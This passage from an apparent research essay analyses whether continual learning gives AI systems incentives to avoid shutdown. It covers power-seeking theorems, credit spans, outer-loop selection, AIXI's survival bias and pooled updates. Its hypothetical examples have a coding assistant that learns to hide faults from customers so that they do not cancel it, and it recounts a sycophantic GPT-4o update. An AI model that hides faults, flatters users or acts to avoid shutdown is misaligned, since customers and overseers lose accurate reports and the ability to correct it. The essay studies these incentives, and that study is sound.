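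The formula for V requires a known reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead studied whether agents would avoid shutdown under most possible rewards. They used Markov decision processes, models with a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible return.

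In this theory, the power of a state is roughly the best return available from it, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so its return there depends on a single random number, and the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the one with the higher reward, the power of its current state is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers.

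Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are distributed among them. There are six ways to do this. An agent that maximises average reward settles in the state with reward 3, which is shutdown in only two of the six. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Take any reward function and any one place to settle, and consider the rearrangements of the rewards that make the agent strictly prefer either that place or somewhere else. At least half favour somewhere else, and more than half do when there are more than two places to settle. Since an agent can't leave the shutdown state, optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

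These theorems treat shutdown differently from premise 1. Turner and colleagues let the shutdown state carry any reward, and the tendency to avoid it arises only because the agent can reach more states while running. Under premise 1, the shutdown state always pays 0, so there is no need to count states: every optimal policy prefers to continue if all other rewards are positive, and none does if they are all negative. The theorems also apply equally to agents with frozen weights and agents that learn in service, so they don't support the claim that continual learning adds something.

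Turner and colleagues' results have limits even for optimal agents. Their result about shutdown holds for agents that maximise average reward. For lower discount factors, they need the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after another, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. They also construct a case in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

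Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about any actual agent. He gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make the agent avoid shutdown, but its actual values would be a lucky accident only if training could easily have produced the others. He compares this to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers is easy on paper, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became a robber. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection by acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

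Thorstad's other objection is that the result depends on how the theorist models shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most agents will tend to enter it. Thorstad has sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But this reply gives up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

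The objection works against the counting argument, but it doesn't change the value of continuing to run. If every state in Dreamland gives a reward of 0, an agent that earns 1 per step while running loses as much by entering a Dreamland with a thousand states as by entering one with a single state.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the result from optimal policies to trained ones. They pair each learned goal that favours shutdown in a new situation with an equally likely one that favours staying active. The second goal swaps the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent receives only once, with that of a state it can keep returning to. The agent visited neither state in training, so both goals fit the training data. If no reward is negative and γ is high enough, continuing is the best choice under the second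 goal because the agent can collect the swapped reward repeatedly.

The threshold for γ depends on how soon the agent can reach a state that it never has to leave, and is about 0.82 if it gets there on its tenth step. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour continuing. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that fit the training data would lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

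The percentage describes a real system only if training picks a goal at random from all those that fit, and Thorstad's comparison casts doubt on that assumption. Krakovna and Kramar list it among their simplifications, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. They also assume that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. A system that learns during deployment keeps adding the situations it meets to its training data, so this last assumption describes it less well the longer it runs.

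*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews these results and cautions that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. The formula for V gives the reward an agent forgoes when someone shuts it down, regardless of how the agent works internally. *The Veto Variable* describes it as an open empirical question whether today's most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

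## Does updating a model during deployment make its training sensitive to shutdown?

A shutdown can deprive an agent of most of its future reward, but this loss affects what the agent learns only if it enters the training updates. According to Premise 3, it does so when a model keeps learning after release. The premise conflates two choices that engineers make separately. Update timing is whether the weights keep changing after release. The credit span is how much of what follows an action counts towards the score that the learning rule gives that action. If no slower process selects among models, the credit span determines the length of Carlsmith's incentivized episode.

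| Weights after release | Credit span | Example | Can a shutdown in service change an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Short | A chat model that learned from ratings of single replies before release | No |
| Fixed | Long | AlphaGo, which learned from the results of whole games of Go | No, though training may already have favoured lasting longer |
| Changing | Short | Cursor Tab, which learns from whether users accept each suggestion | Only if it comes before the user responds |
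| Changing | Long | An imagined assistant that its company retrains every night on a quarter's profit | Yes |

AlphaGo's weights were frozen when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Behdin and colleagues list it with several other landmark systems that stopped learning at deployment. Cursor Tab learns all day, but if a user turns it off tomorrow because of a suggestion it makes today, that suggestion's score doesn't change. Of the four systems, only the assistant with nightly training fits the argument about survival.

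### How a shutdown enters an update

Cursor trains Tab with a policy-gradient method, a kind of learning rule that adjusts the weights directly towards actions that scored well. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the formula for the case where each action earns a single reward. With a general score G in place of that reward, the update is:

change in θ = α × average of [G × ∇ log π(a | s)]

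Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, and π(a | s) for the probability that the model gives action a in situation s. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more likely. A higher score moves them further in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the version developers use for chat models, in which the model writes completions to prompts, a second model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights.

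The credit span enters through G. For a span of K steps,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K

and for Tab, K is 1. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so training favours showing it when p is above 25%.

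Now let p(a) be the chance that someone shuts the model down within the credit span after action a, and let L be the reward that the shutdown takes out of the score. If action a would score Q(a) on average without any shutdowns, it now scores

Q(a) − p(a) × L

The probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to 1, and this has a useful consequence. Adding the same constant c to the score of every action leaves the average update unchanged, because

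Σ π(a | s) × c × ∇ log π(a | s) = c × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = c × ∇1 = 0

The update favours actions that prevent shutdown only if the shutdown falls within the credit span and its probability depends on the action. If the shutdown falls outside the span, L is 0 and the shutdown doesn't affect the update. If it falls inside the span but is equally likely after every action, as when a contract expires on a fixed date, then p(a) × L is the same for every action and cancels out.

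The calculation assumes that a shutdown removes the same amount of reward whichever action came before it. If one action would have brought its reward later, even an unavoidable shutdown removes some of its credit, much as extra discounting would. This weakens actions with delayed rewards in general but does not favour preventing the shutdown. The cancellation also holds only on average. In any single run that ends early, every recent action gets a lower score, including actions that had nothing to do with the ending, and these errors take many runs to even out.

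### Two models that learn every night

Suppose a company sells two coding assistants and retrains both every night. Each customer has its own copy, and the company pools the records from all the copies. It scores one assistant on the customer's rating of each conversation and the other on the profit each copy brings in by the end of the quarter.

A copy of each finds a fault in code it wrote last month. It can tell the customer or hide the fault. Telling the customer raises the rating by 1 point and saves the company 1 unit of profit in repairs, but it raises the chance that the customer cancels the next day from 2% to 10%. A copy that stays in service earns 1 unit of profit a day, and 60 working days remain in the quarter.

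For the assistant with conversation ratings, telling the customer about the fault scores 1 point more than hiding it. The cancellation comes after the company has finalised the score, so the nightly update favours honesty. For the assistant with the profit score, the expected loss from cancellation is 6 units if it tells the customer and 1.2 if it hides the fault. After accounting for the saving on repairs, hiding the fault scores 3.8 units more, so the nightly update favours hiding it.

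The preference depends on the date. With 12 working days left in the quarter, the expected loss from the extra risk of cancellation is only 0.96 units, so telling the customer is again preferred. The preference also depends on which assistants' profit the company counts. If a customer who cancels moves straight to the company's other assistant and brings in as much profit there, and the score includes that profit, the cancellation doesn't lower the score.

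Both assistants learn every night, so the difference between them comes entirely from the credit span. The profit-scored assistant would still have learned to hide faults if the company had trained it once on last year's records, frozen it and released it. Updating after release adds records of its current customers, including which of its actions make them cancel. A long credit span can therefore produce a tendency to avoid cancellation without live learning, though live learning can keep correcting and strengthening that tendency.

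Combining nightly updates with a quarterly score is also hard in practice. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that the formula works only if the actions come from the model being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to get fresh data. With a quarterly score, the company won't know the profit from today's conversations for up to 60 working days, and by then it will have updated the assistant up to 60 times. It could avoid the wait by training a value estimate to predict the rest of the quarter's profit, but then the quality of the updates would depend on the accuracy of the prediction.

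### What companies reward on live traffic

According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the dominant way to improve language models is offline, with a model "trained and deployed as a static artifact". Researchers are building tools to change that, such as the service presented in *CLaaS* (2026), which collects an agent's live runs in a buffer and trains the agent on them while it works. Companies that already train on live signals have published enough to show how far into the future their rewards extend.

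| System | How often a new version appears | What the reward scores | How the company checks versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | One suggestion, by whether the user accepts it | Share of suggestions that users accept |
| Cursor Composer | About every 5 hours | Edits, with a response usually within an hour | Test suites, and A/B tests with users |
| Meta's chat characters | 15 versions in about 20 months | One reply | Seven-day A/B tests of engagement |
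| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Five major updates in its first year | One reply, partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Offline tests, expert testers and small A/B tests |

An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results.

The credit spans in the table run from seconds to about an hour. Tab's real reward is more complicated than the example with 0.75 and −0.25, since it also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to show more suggestions. That may extend credit slightly past one suggestion, but nowhere near the point where a developer stops using the product. The method evidently works over this short span. By Cursor's own figures, the new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

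*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the artificial characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model that learned from trained annotators which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply. It ended up using only two of these predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them to pick training examples. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning. Another team at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), used user reactions more directly in the reward by training a model called P[Love] on signals such as emoji reactions, which are sparse and sometimes adversarial.

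OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause this, and that the user ratings weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This did not require a long credit span, because agreeable replies earn good ratings straight away. Flattery may well keep users coming back, but training could strengthen it without the reward counting their return.

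These spans may get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less often. Cursor is adapting Composer's training to feedback that is rarer but covers a complete outcome. A longer task leaves more time for a shutdown before the score arrives. But even a one-day span would miss most decisions to withdraw a model, which tend to come after weeks of use.

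### The case for learning without end

Behdin and colleagues argue that far more deployed systems should learn continually. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, where a system cannot behave optimally with the capacity and data it has but still receives a reward signal that measures its performance. Unlike a checkers program that has already solved the game, most systems work in a world too large and changeable for them to run out of things to learn.

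A deployed system's environment can change for several reasons. The system's own actions can change it, as when a recommender changes what users like. Outside conditions can also change, people can want different things from the system, and situations can arise that training never covered. In a small simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. Robots trained in simulators have a similar problem because friction, wear and sensor noise differ in the real world. One method cut the real data needed to teach a robot to grasp from 580,000 samples to 5,000, but Behdin and colleagues point out that a robot trained this way still stops learning once it is deployed.

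Their largest example besides Cursor Tab is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. In 2021 it began matching riders with drivers through an algorithm that updates its value estimates as rides happen. Sending a driver across town changes which riders that driver can serve next, and the algorithm uses its value estimates to credit the original match with some of the later benefit. Lyft reports millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. But a single match presumably has almost no effect on the chance that Lyft retires the algorithm, so the condition that shutdown depend on the action fails.

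Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that companies already adapt by retraining periodically. They accept that this can count as continual learning, but they want the system itself to determine when and how it updates, without waiting for people to notice a decline. They also answer the objection that a fixed system is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively, saying that fixed systems degrade as the world changes, which carries its own risks. This shows that a system needs updating, but it doesn't explain why frequent retraining with a human check on each version would not be enough. Lyft's engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested theirs by alternating it with the older algorithm in live service.

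This argument is almost entirely about when to update. A company could accept it and still score each action by what happens in the next few minutes, as Cursor does with Tab. The advice on monitoring does bear on shutdown. Behdin and colleagues tell companies to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves. Activating the fallback would replace the learner, and the probability of that depends on what the monitors notice. If the credit span reached past that point, the updates would favour any behaviour that kept the monitors from switching, whether by doing good work or by hiding faults well.

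### A game against one's past self

A short credit span therefore looks like enough protection, provided that the learning rule ignores what comes after that span. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether it does in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned that a learning system can improve its score by changing the data it will receive later. For example, a news recommender can learn to predict clicks better, or it can change its audience until their clicks are easier to predict.

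Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on the last one, which it cannot observe:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the current reward should count, and an agent passed the test if it defected. They wanted defection because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to reshape its surroundings for later gain.

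Agents trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, passed, almost never learning to cooperate. The same cancellation that removes the effect of an unavoidable shutdown explains this result. The agent's previous move adds the same amount to its reward whichever move it makes now, so that amount drops out of the average update, and only the 1/2 gained by defecting remains.

Carlsmith suspects that such rules usually behave this way but was unsure about one point. An agent whose past self cooperated gets a better reward than expected, which might reinforce whatever it does next, including cooperating again. This can happen in any one update, but the effect averages to zero over the agent's own choices. The agent sometimes defects in the same favourable position, and the extra reward reinforces that too, more strongly per case because defecting is rarer. The cancellation depends on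 the data coming from the current version of the model. If engineers train on old data without correcting for its age, the effect may not cancel, and the update can reinforce whatever older versions were doing when things went well. Cursor keeps its data fresh for accuracy, but fresh data also helps keep the credit span as short as intended.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which is a second and slower selection process. In population-based training, many agents learn side by side. Every T steps, the outer loop ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes the copies' learning rates. The inner loop still used REINFORCE with γ = 0, but with the outer loop added, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations and with short intervals between selections. A supervised version of the test, in which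 a worse prediction now made a later target easier to predict, showed the same pattern.

They identified two mechanisms. In the simpler one, the outer loop judges agents over a longer stretch of time. An agent that cooperates at one step starts the next with a better reward, so it ranks above agents that defected if selection happens then. To isolate this mechanism, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

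Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, so there had to be another cause. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, which raises its current reward. A lone defector among cooperators earns 1/2 the first time it defects but −1/2 at every later step, so it soon ranks last. Selecting on current reward alone therefore still favours agents that habitually cooperate.

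To isolate this mechanism, one experiment used Q-learning with γ set to 0 and no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here each estimate was the action's average reward so far, and the agent picked at random one time in ten. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent should defect. But in 3 of 5 runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time.

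An agent that mostly cooperates has usually just cooperated when it chooses to cooperate again, so its average reward for cooperating stays close to 0. When defecting looks better, the agent starts to defect, but its defections then follow one another and earn −1/2 each, so its average for defecting falls until cooperating looks better again. In the cooperative runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07. This agent gave no weight to future reward, but it credited cooperation with the benefits of the situation in which it usually cooperated. Pardo and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake when they could not tell how much time was left, and attributed an ending that came at a fixed time to their position.

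The result is fragile because it depends on how the agents are initialized. In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 agents cooperated most of the time, but only because Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one invented memory of a defection with a reward of −1/2 and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this initialization, the agents always defected. Agents that learned to cooperate kept cooperating, even in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

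Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each agent to a different copy at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next agent in that copy. This brought cooperation close to the level without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with 10 agents and selection at every step. No Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time.

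Context swapping failed in a less artificial simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and the mix of users. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Context swapping did little to slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to the task because the copies of the audience grow different over time and need different recommendations. A company that moved its assistants between customers would face a similar problem, since an assistant does better work for a customer it knows.

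### Selection among versions

An outer loop can therefore reward long-range behaviour that the inner rule does not reward. The assistant that learns every night from conversation ratings gets updates that favour telling customers about faults. The company might also try two versions of it and keep whichever has more customers left at the end of the quarter. If, in 100 conversations about faults, the version that tells the customer loses 10 customers and the version that hides the fault loses 2, the company keeps the version that hides faults. It does so even though no nightly update counted cancellations.

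Selection and the nightly updates now push in opposite directions, and the result depends on their relative strength. Between selections, about 60 nightly updates push the surviving version back towards honesty. This is consistent with Krueger and colleagues' finding that cooperation needed large populations and frequent selection.

Companies run loops of this kind. Meta based its rewards on single replies, but it compared new versions with the old in seven-day tests of engagement. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public did better than the baseline, the best by 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. A habit that brought users back on the sixth day would have improved a version's results in these tests even if it earned no reward in the ten minutes after a reply. OpenAI's small-scale tests measured usage patterns as well as ratings, and it gave their good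 results more weight than the unease of some expert testers when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Carlsmith expects outer loops to be much weaker than the training updates. His outer loops also include researchers trying many learning algorithms and keeping what works, and the general tendency of models that spread their traits to become more common. He thinks these two are weak enough to ignore when estimating the risk of scheming, where an AI fakes good behaviour during training to gain power. A simple calculation supports his expectation for products such as Meta's. A choice between two versions carries at most one bit of information, so eight such choices carry at most eight bits, too few to build a complicated strategy for staying in service. A single training run, by contrast, adjusts the weights many times using large amounts of scored data.

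Outer loops can still select between strategies that training has already produced. Carlsmith's comparison is most convincing where the inner rule opposes the long-range behaviour, as in the fault example. When two habits earn the same reward within each conversation, the inner rule favours neither, so even a weak outer loop can determine which one prevails. Faster loops also carry more information. Cursor can test and release several versions of Composer in a day, but its test suites check for regressions in coding and would not detect whether customers stayed for another month.

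Some outer loops run without anyone designing them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes one in which users share a model's good outputs and reject its bad ones, and later models learn from what was shared. The next generation in effect trains on an implicit reward that the developer did not write and may find hard to control. Each cycle takes months, and the loop works even if every model's weights are frozen during deployment. If users keep sharing plans that tie them more closely to the model, the next generation will learn to write similar plans.

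## How can a system learn from a shutdown it does not survive?

A shutdown can affect an update only if the training data contain a record of it. The company that scored its assistant on quarterly profit had such records because it pooled the work of many copies and could compare the copies customers kept with those they cancelled. Suppose instead that there is only one CodeBot, which trains every night on that day's work, and the company switches it off for good on the hundredth day. The hundredth update never runs, and even if an engineer ran it, it would adjust weights that nobody would use again. The data for the first 99 updates contain no example of a shutdown.

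The formulas for the value of continuing assign a reward of zero to every step after a shutdown, but that zero affects learning only if someone records it in the data. A learning rule can compare a recorded 0 with an expected 1 and make the preceding action less likely, but it can't learn from a step that has no record. A missing reward does not count as a negative one, so designers who want an ending to count against a system have to choose a reward for it. Pu, Li and colleagues did this in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), where they trained a language model to repair software. They gave a run −0.2 if it crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 if its patch failed the tests.

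### Growing confidence in survival

Martin and colleagues proved a formal version of the problem for AIXI, an idealised agent. They interpret any shortfall from 1 in the total of its predicted probabilities as its chance of death. Suppose AIXI's true environment has a 1% chance of ending its run at every step. AIXI also considers a safe environment that produces the same observations in the same proportions but never ends the run. The safe environment's probabilities add up to 1, so it gives each observation a slightly higher probability than the risky environment does. Every step the agent survives therefore multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.99. If the odds start even, they fall to about 0.37 to 1 after 100 steps and about 1 to 23,000 after 1,000.

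By Theorem 10, these odds never rise, however large the true risk, because only the agent's own death could raise them and the agent cannot learn from that. By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes. Martin and colleagues attribute this to an observation selection effect, since AIXI's data come only from histories in which it is still alive. With a constant 1% risk of death per step, only about one run in 23,000 lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent in that run is almost certain that it is safe.

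This result weakens the argument about survival. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, removing the 1% risk of shutdown at each step is worth 49.7 in discounted reward, but an agent that estimates the risk as zero would give up nothing to remove it. A learner that relies only on its own experience undervalues protection more the longer it runs.

AIXI may still expect to die if it acts differently. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. AIXI never jumps. While it stays put, its observations would be the same whether or not jumping was fatal, so the odds it assigns to the two possibilities do not change. AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them. It can therefore believe indefinitely that a particular action is fatal, but that belief has to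 come from its initial assumptions.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability represents death. It can also arise because some of the programs AIXI uses to predict its environment stop producing predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a chance of dying. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance and assuming the worst about it. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst case is zero reward forever, which gives every policy the same value as before. Their objection weakens the claim that AIXI has beliefs about its own death, but the selection effect doesn't depend on that claim, because a learner that updates only on its own observations never observes its own ending.

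### Mistakes that a learner can make only once

Reinforcement learning theory usually avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered agents that are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. If no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent is certain either to be destroyed or to be incapacitated, meaning that it reaches a position where it no longer has any real chance of being destroyed.

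Such an agent has to keep trying everything because it can never rule out that one more try would bring maximal reward from then on. If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

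They also built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices, and the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. They tested it in a ten-by-ten grid world with hidden traps, where the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and collected more reward than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. However, a trapped agent received −30 at every later step, so unlike an agent that has been switched off, it kept receiving data about its mistake.

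Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved a similar limit for learners facing irreparable mistakes. In general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is of a kind that an algorithm could learn if there were no danger, the learner can come to do as well as the mentor while its rate of asking falls towards zero. Part of the difficulty, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), is that a learner observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. The learner in that paper acts alone in situations close to those it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. The safety of these learners depends on knowledge from outside their own experience.

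Research on learning without resets most closely resembles deployment, because the learner has to continue from wherever its last action left it. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the usual training in episodes hides the work of resetting the environment, and that algorithms designed for it can do badly without resets. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes a simulated task of catching a ball in a cup. A learner that simply kept practising failed even though no mistake was irreversible, while one that also learned to return to its starting position succeeded.

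Even this research mostly leaves out the possibility that an agent is permanently stopped. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives an agent a single long trial in an unfamiliar environment, as when a robot must retrieve an object from a collapsed building, but assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) guarantees that its agents can learn in one attempt whatever they can learn over many, but only under ergodicity, which means roughly that an agent can always get from any state to any other. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that varies how recoverable mistakes are in eight robot-handling tasks, criticizes earlier work for either restricting itself to reversible environments or mentioning irreversible states without measuring their effect.

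### Interruptions the system survives

A learner can, however, get data from an interruption it survives. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies agents that can get permanently stuck, for example when a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach, and that can call a supervisor to reset the scene. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a separate controller takes over when a simulated robot gets into danger, and the robot's main policy keeps learning. In logs from single training runs, this method triggered the controller 2.1 to 4.2 times less often than a variant without one of its components. Because nobody repeated the runs, this is weak evidence that a learner can come to need fewer interruptions.

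A system can learn from a pause that stopping reduces its reward only if the lost time appears in its return. Suppose an assistant earns 1 a day with γ at 0.9, and the company pauses it for three days after today. If the data include those three days with zero reward, today's return falls from 10 to about 7.56. If the data go straight from today to the first day after the pause, the return stays at 10.

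What a system learns from a pause also has to carry over to a permanent shutdown. This is plausible if both tend to follow the same events, such as a customer's complaint, because avoiding complaints then prevents both. A system that learns in deployment will experience real pauses, and so will a system in closed training if its designers include them. The off switch in the grid world of Leike and colleagues caused a pause of this kind, since the frozen agent kept losing points until the episode ended.

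### A thousand copies and one update

A copy that is shut down for good can still affect learning if other copies share its weights. Large-scale training already works this way. Pu and colleagues pooled 2,880 runs into each update when training an agent to operate everyday software applications. The contents of the pooled update depend on how the engineers treat the runs that ended early.

Suppose 1,000 copies of CodeBot share weights and each finds a fault in its own code, which 100 report to the customer and 900 hide. Customers cancel ten of the 100 that told them, and the company retires those ten before the end of the scoring period. Every other copy scores 1. Pu and colleagues turn each score into an update by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. If this result, called the advantage, is positive, the copy's behaviour becomes more likely.

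| Treatment of the ten retired runs | Runs in the update | Advantage of each retired run | Advantage of each other run | Total for telling | Total for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 990 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scored 0 | 1,000 | −9.95 | +0.10 | −90.5 | +90.5 |

If the engineers drop the retired runs, the remaining scores are all 1, and the shared weights get no information about the cancellations. If they score the retired runs as 0, the ten retired copies outweigh the 90 that told the customer and stayed in service, so the update favours hiding faults.

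Dropping the runs that ended in shutdown can also reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the customers who stay are grateful, so the 90 surviving copies that told them score 1.05 each. If the ten copies that were shut down count as zeros, telling averages 0.945, which is worse than the 1 for hiding. If they are dropped, telling averages 1.05, so the update favours it. The engineers have then reproduced AIXI's selection effect, because the shared weights learn only from copies that survived.

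Pu and colleagues decide which runs to drop based on what ended them. A run scores 0 if the agent caused the failure, for example by writing an endless loop, but they drop it if the server crashed. Otherwise, with rewards of only 0 or 1, a 0 could mean either a broken server or a bad agent. Their training runs had levelled off at about 47 points on their benchmark before they stabilised the servers and introduced this rule. Comparable training runs later reached 73 or 74, although they can't tell how much of the gain came from dropping runs. They acknowledge that if agent failures are wrongly attributed to the server, the remaining data overstate the agent's performance. A customer's cancellation looks like an outside event, so a company using a similar rule might well drop runs that end that way.

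Researchers cancel other runs to save time. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work at a computer's command line. They started 560 runs for each batch of 512 and cancelled any still going when the batch was full. In one step they measured, 48 of 561 runs were cancelled, and none of them was used in the update. The cancelled runs came disproportionately from the hardest tasks.

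Pooling matters because retirements are rare. If each copy has a 1% chance of retirement, a group of eight contains at least one retired copy about 8% of the time, a group of 32 about 28% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost always. Closed training can pool this many copies as easily as continual learning can. Deployment adds real customers, whose reasons for cancelling may be hard to simulate. But pooling only trains the shared weights on the reward lost when some of the copies are retired. If the company withdraws all 1,000 at once, no copy is left to benefit from an update.

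### Learning before the end

A system can also learn about a shutdown while it is still running, if its value estimates already reflect what usually happens next. The group comparison in the CodeBot example assumes that many copies face the same situation, which rarely happens with real customers. Yang and colleagues instead train a critic, a second network that estimates the return from each point in a task. The reward arrives only at the end of a run, and the critic spreads credit for it over the earlier steps.

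A critic could do the same with a loss. Suppose past copies of the assistant that earns 1 a day received a cancellation notice with three working days left, and the data record their endings as terminations. With γ at 0.9, the critic learns that a copy with such a notice is worth 2.71, while one that continues forever is worth 10. If another copy does something today that brings a notice tonight, the learning rule credits today's action with 1 + 0.9 × 2.71, or about 3.44, instead of 10. This update can happen three days before the copy stops. If the customer then changes their mind, the copy stays in service with the changed weights.

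If the data recorded those endings as truncations instead, the notice would carry no penalty. A more accurate critic would not solve this. In some of their earlier runs, Yang and colleagues trained a critic to predict returns more accurately, but the agent's reward did not improve. They explain that better predictions can't reveal progress that the scoring never rewarded. Nor can they reveal a loss that the data leave out.

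*Arrive and Survive* (2026) found a practical version of AIXI's error in a method that trains simulated robots to reach goals by learning which states tend to follow which. When a failure ends a run, no further states follow, so the method learns only from the futures it observed and overestimates the value of risky behaviour. Adding one bit of data, which records whether the run ended in failure, corrected the estimates, and the robots survived more often and reached their goals more often. The correction works in closed episodes, and a company could apply it to a deployed system by recording which copies it retired and when.

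### Rehearsed shutdowns and knowledge from text

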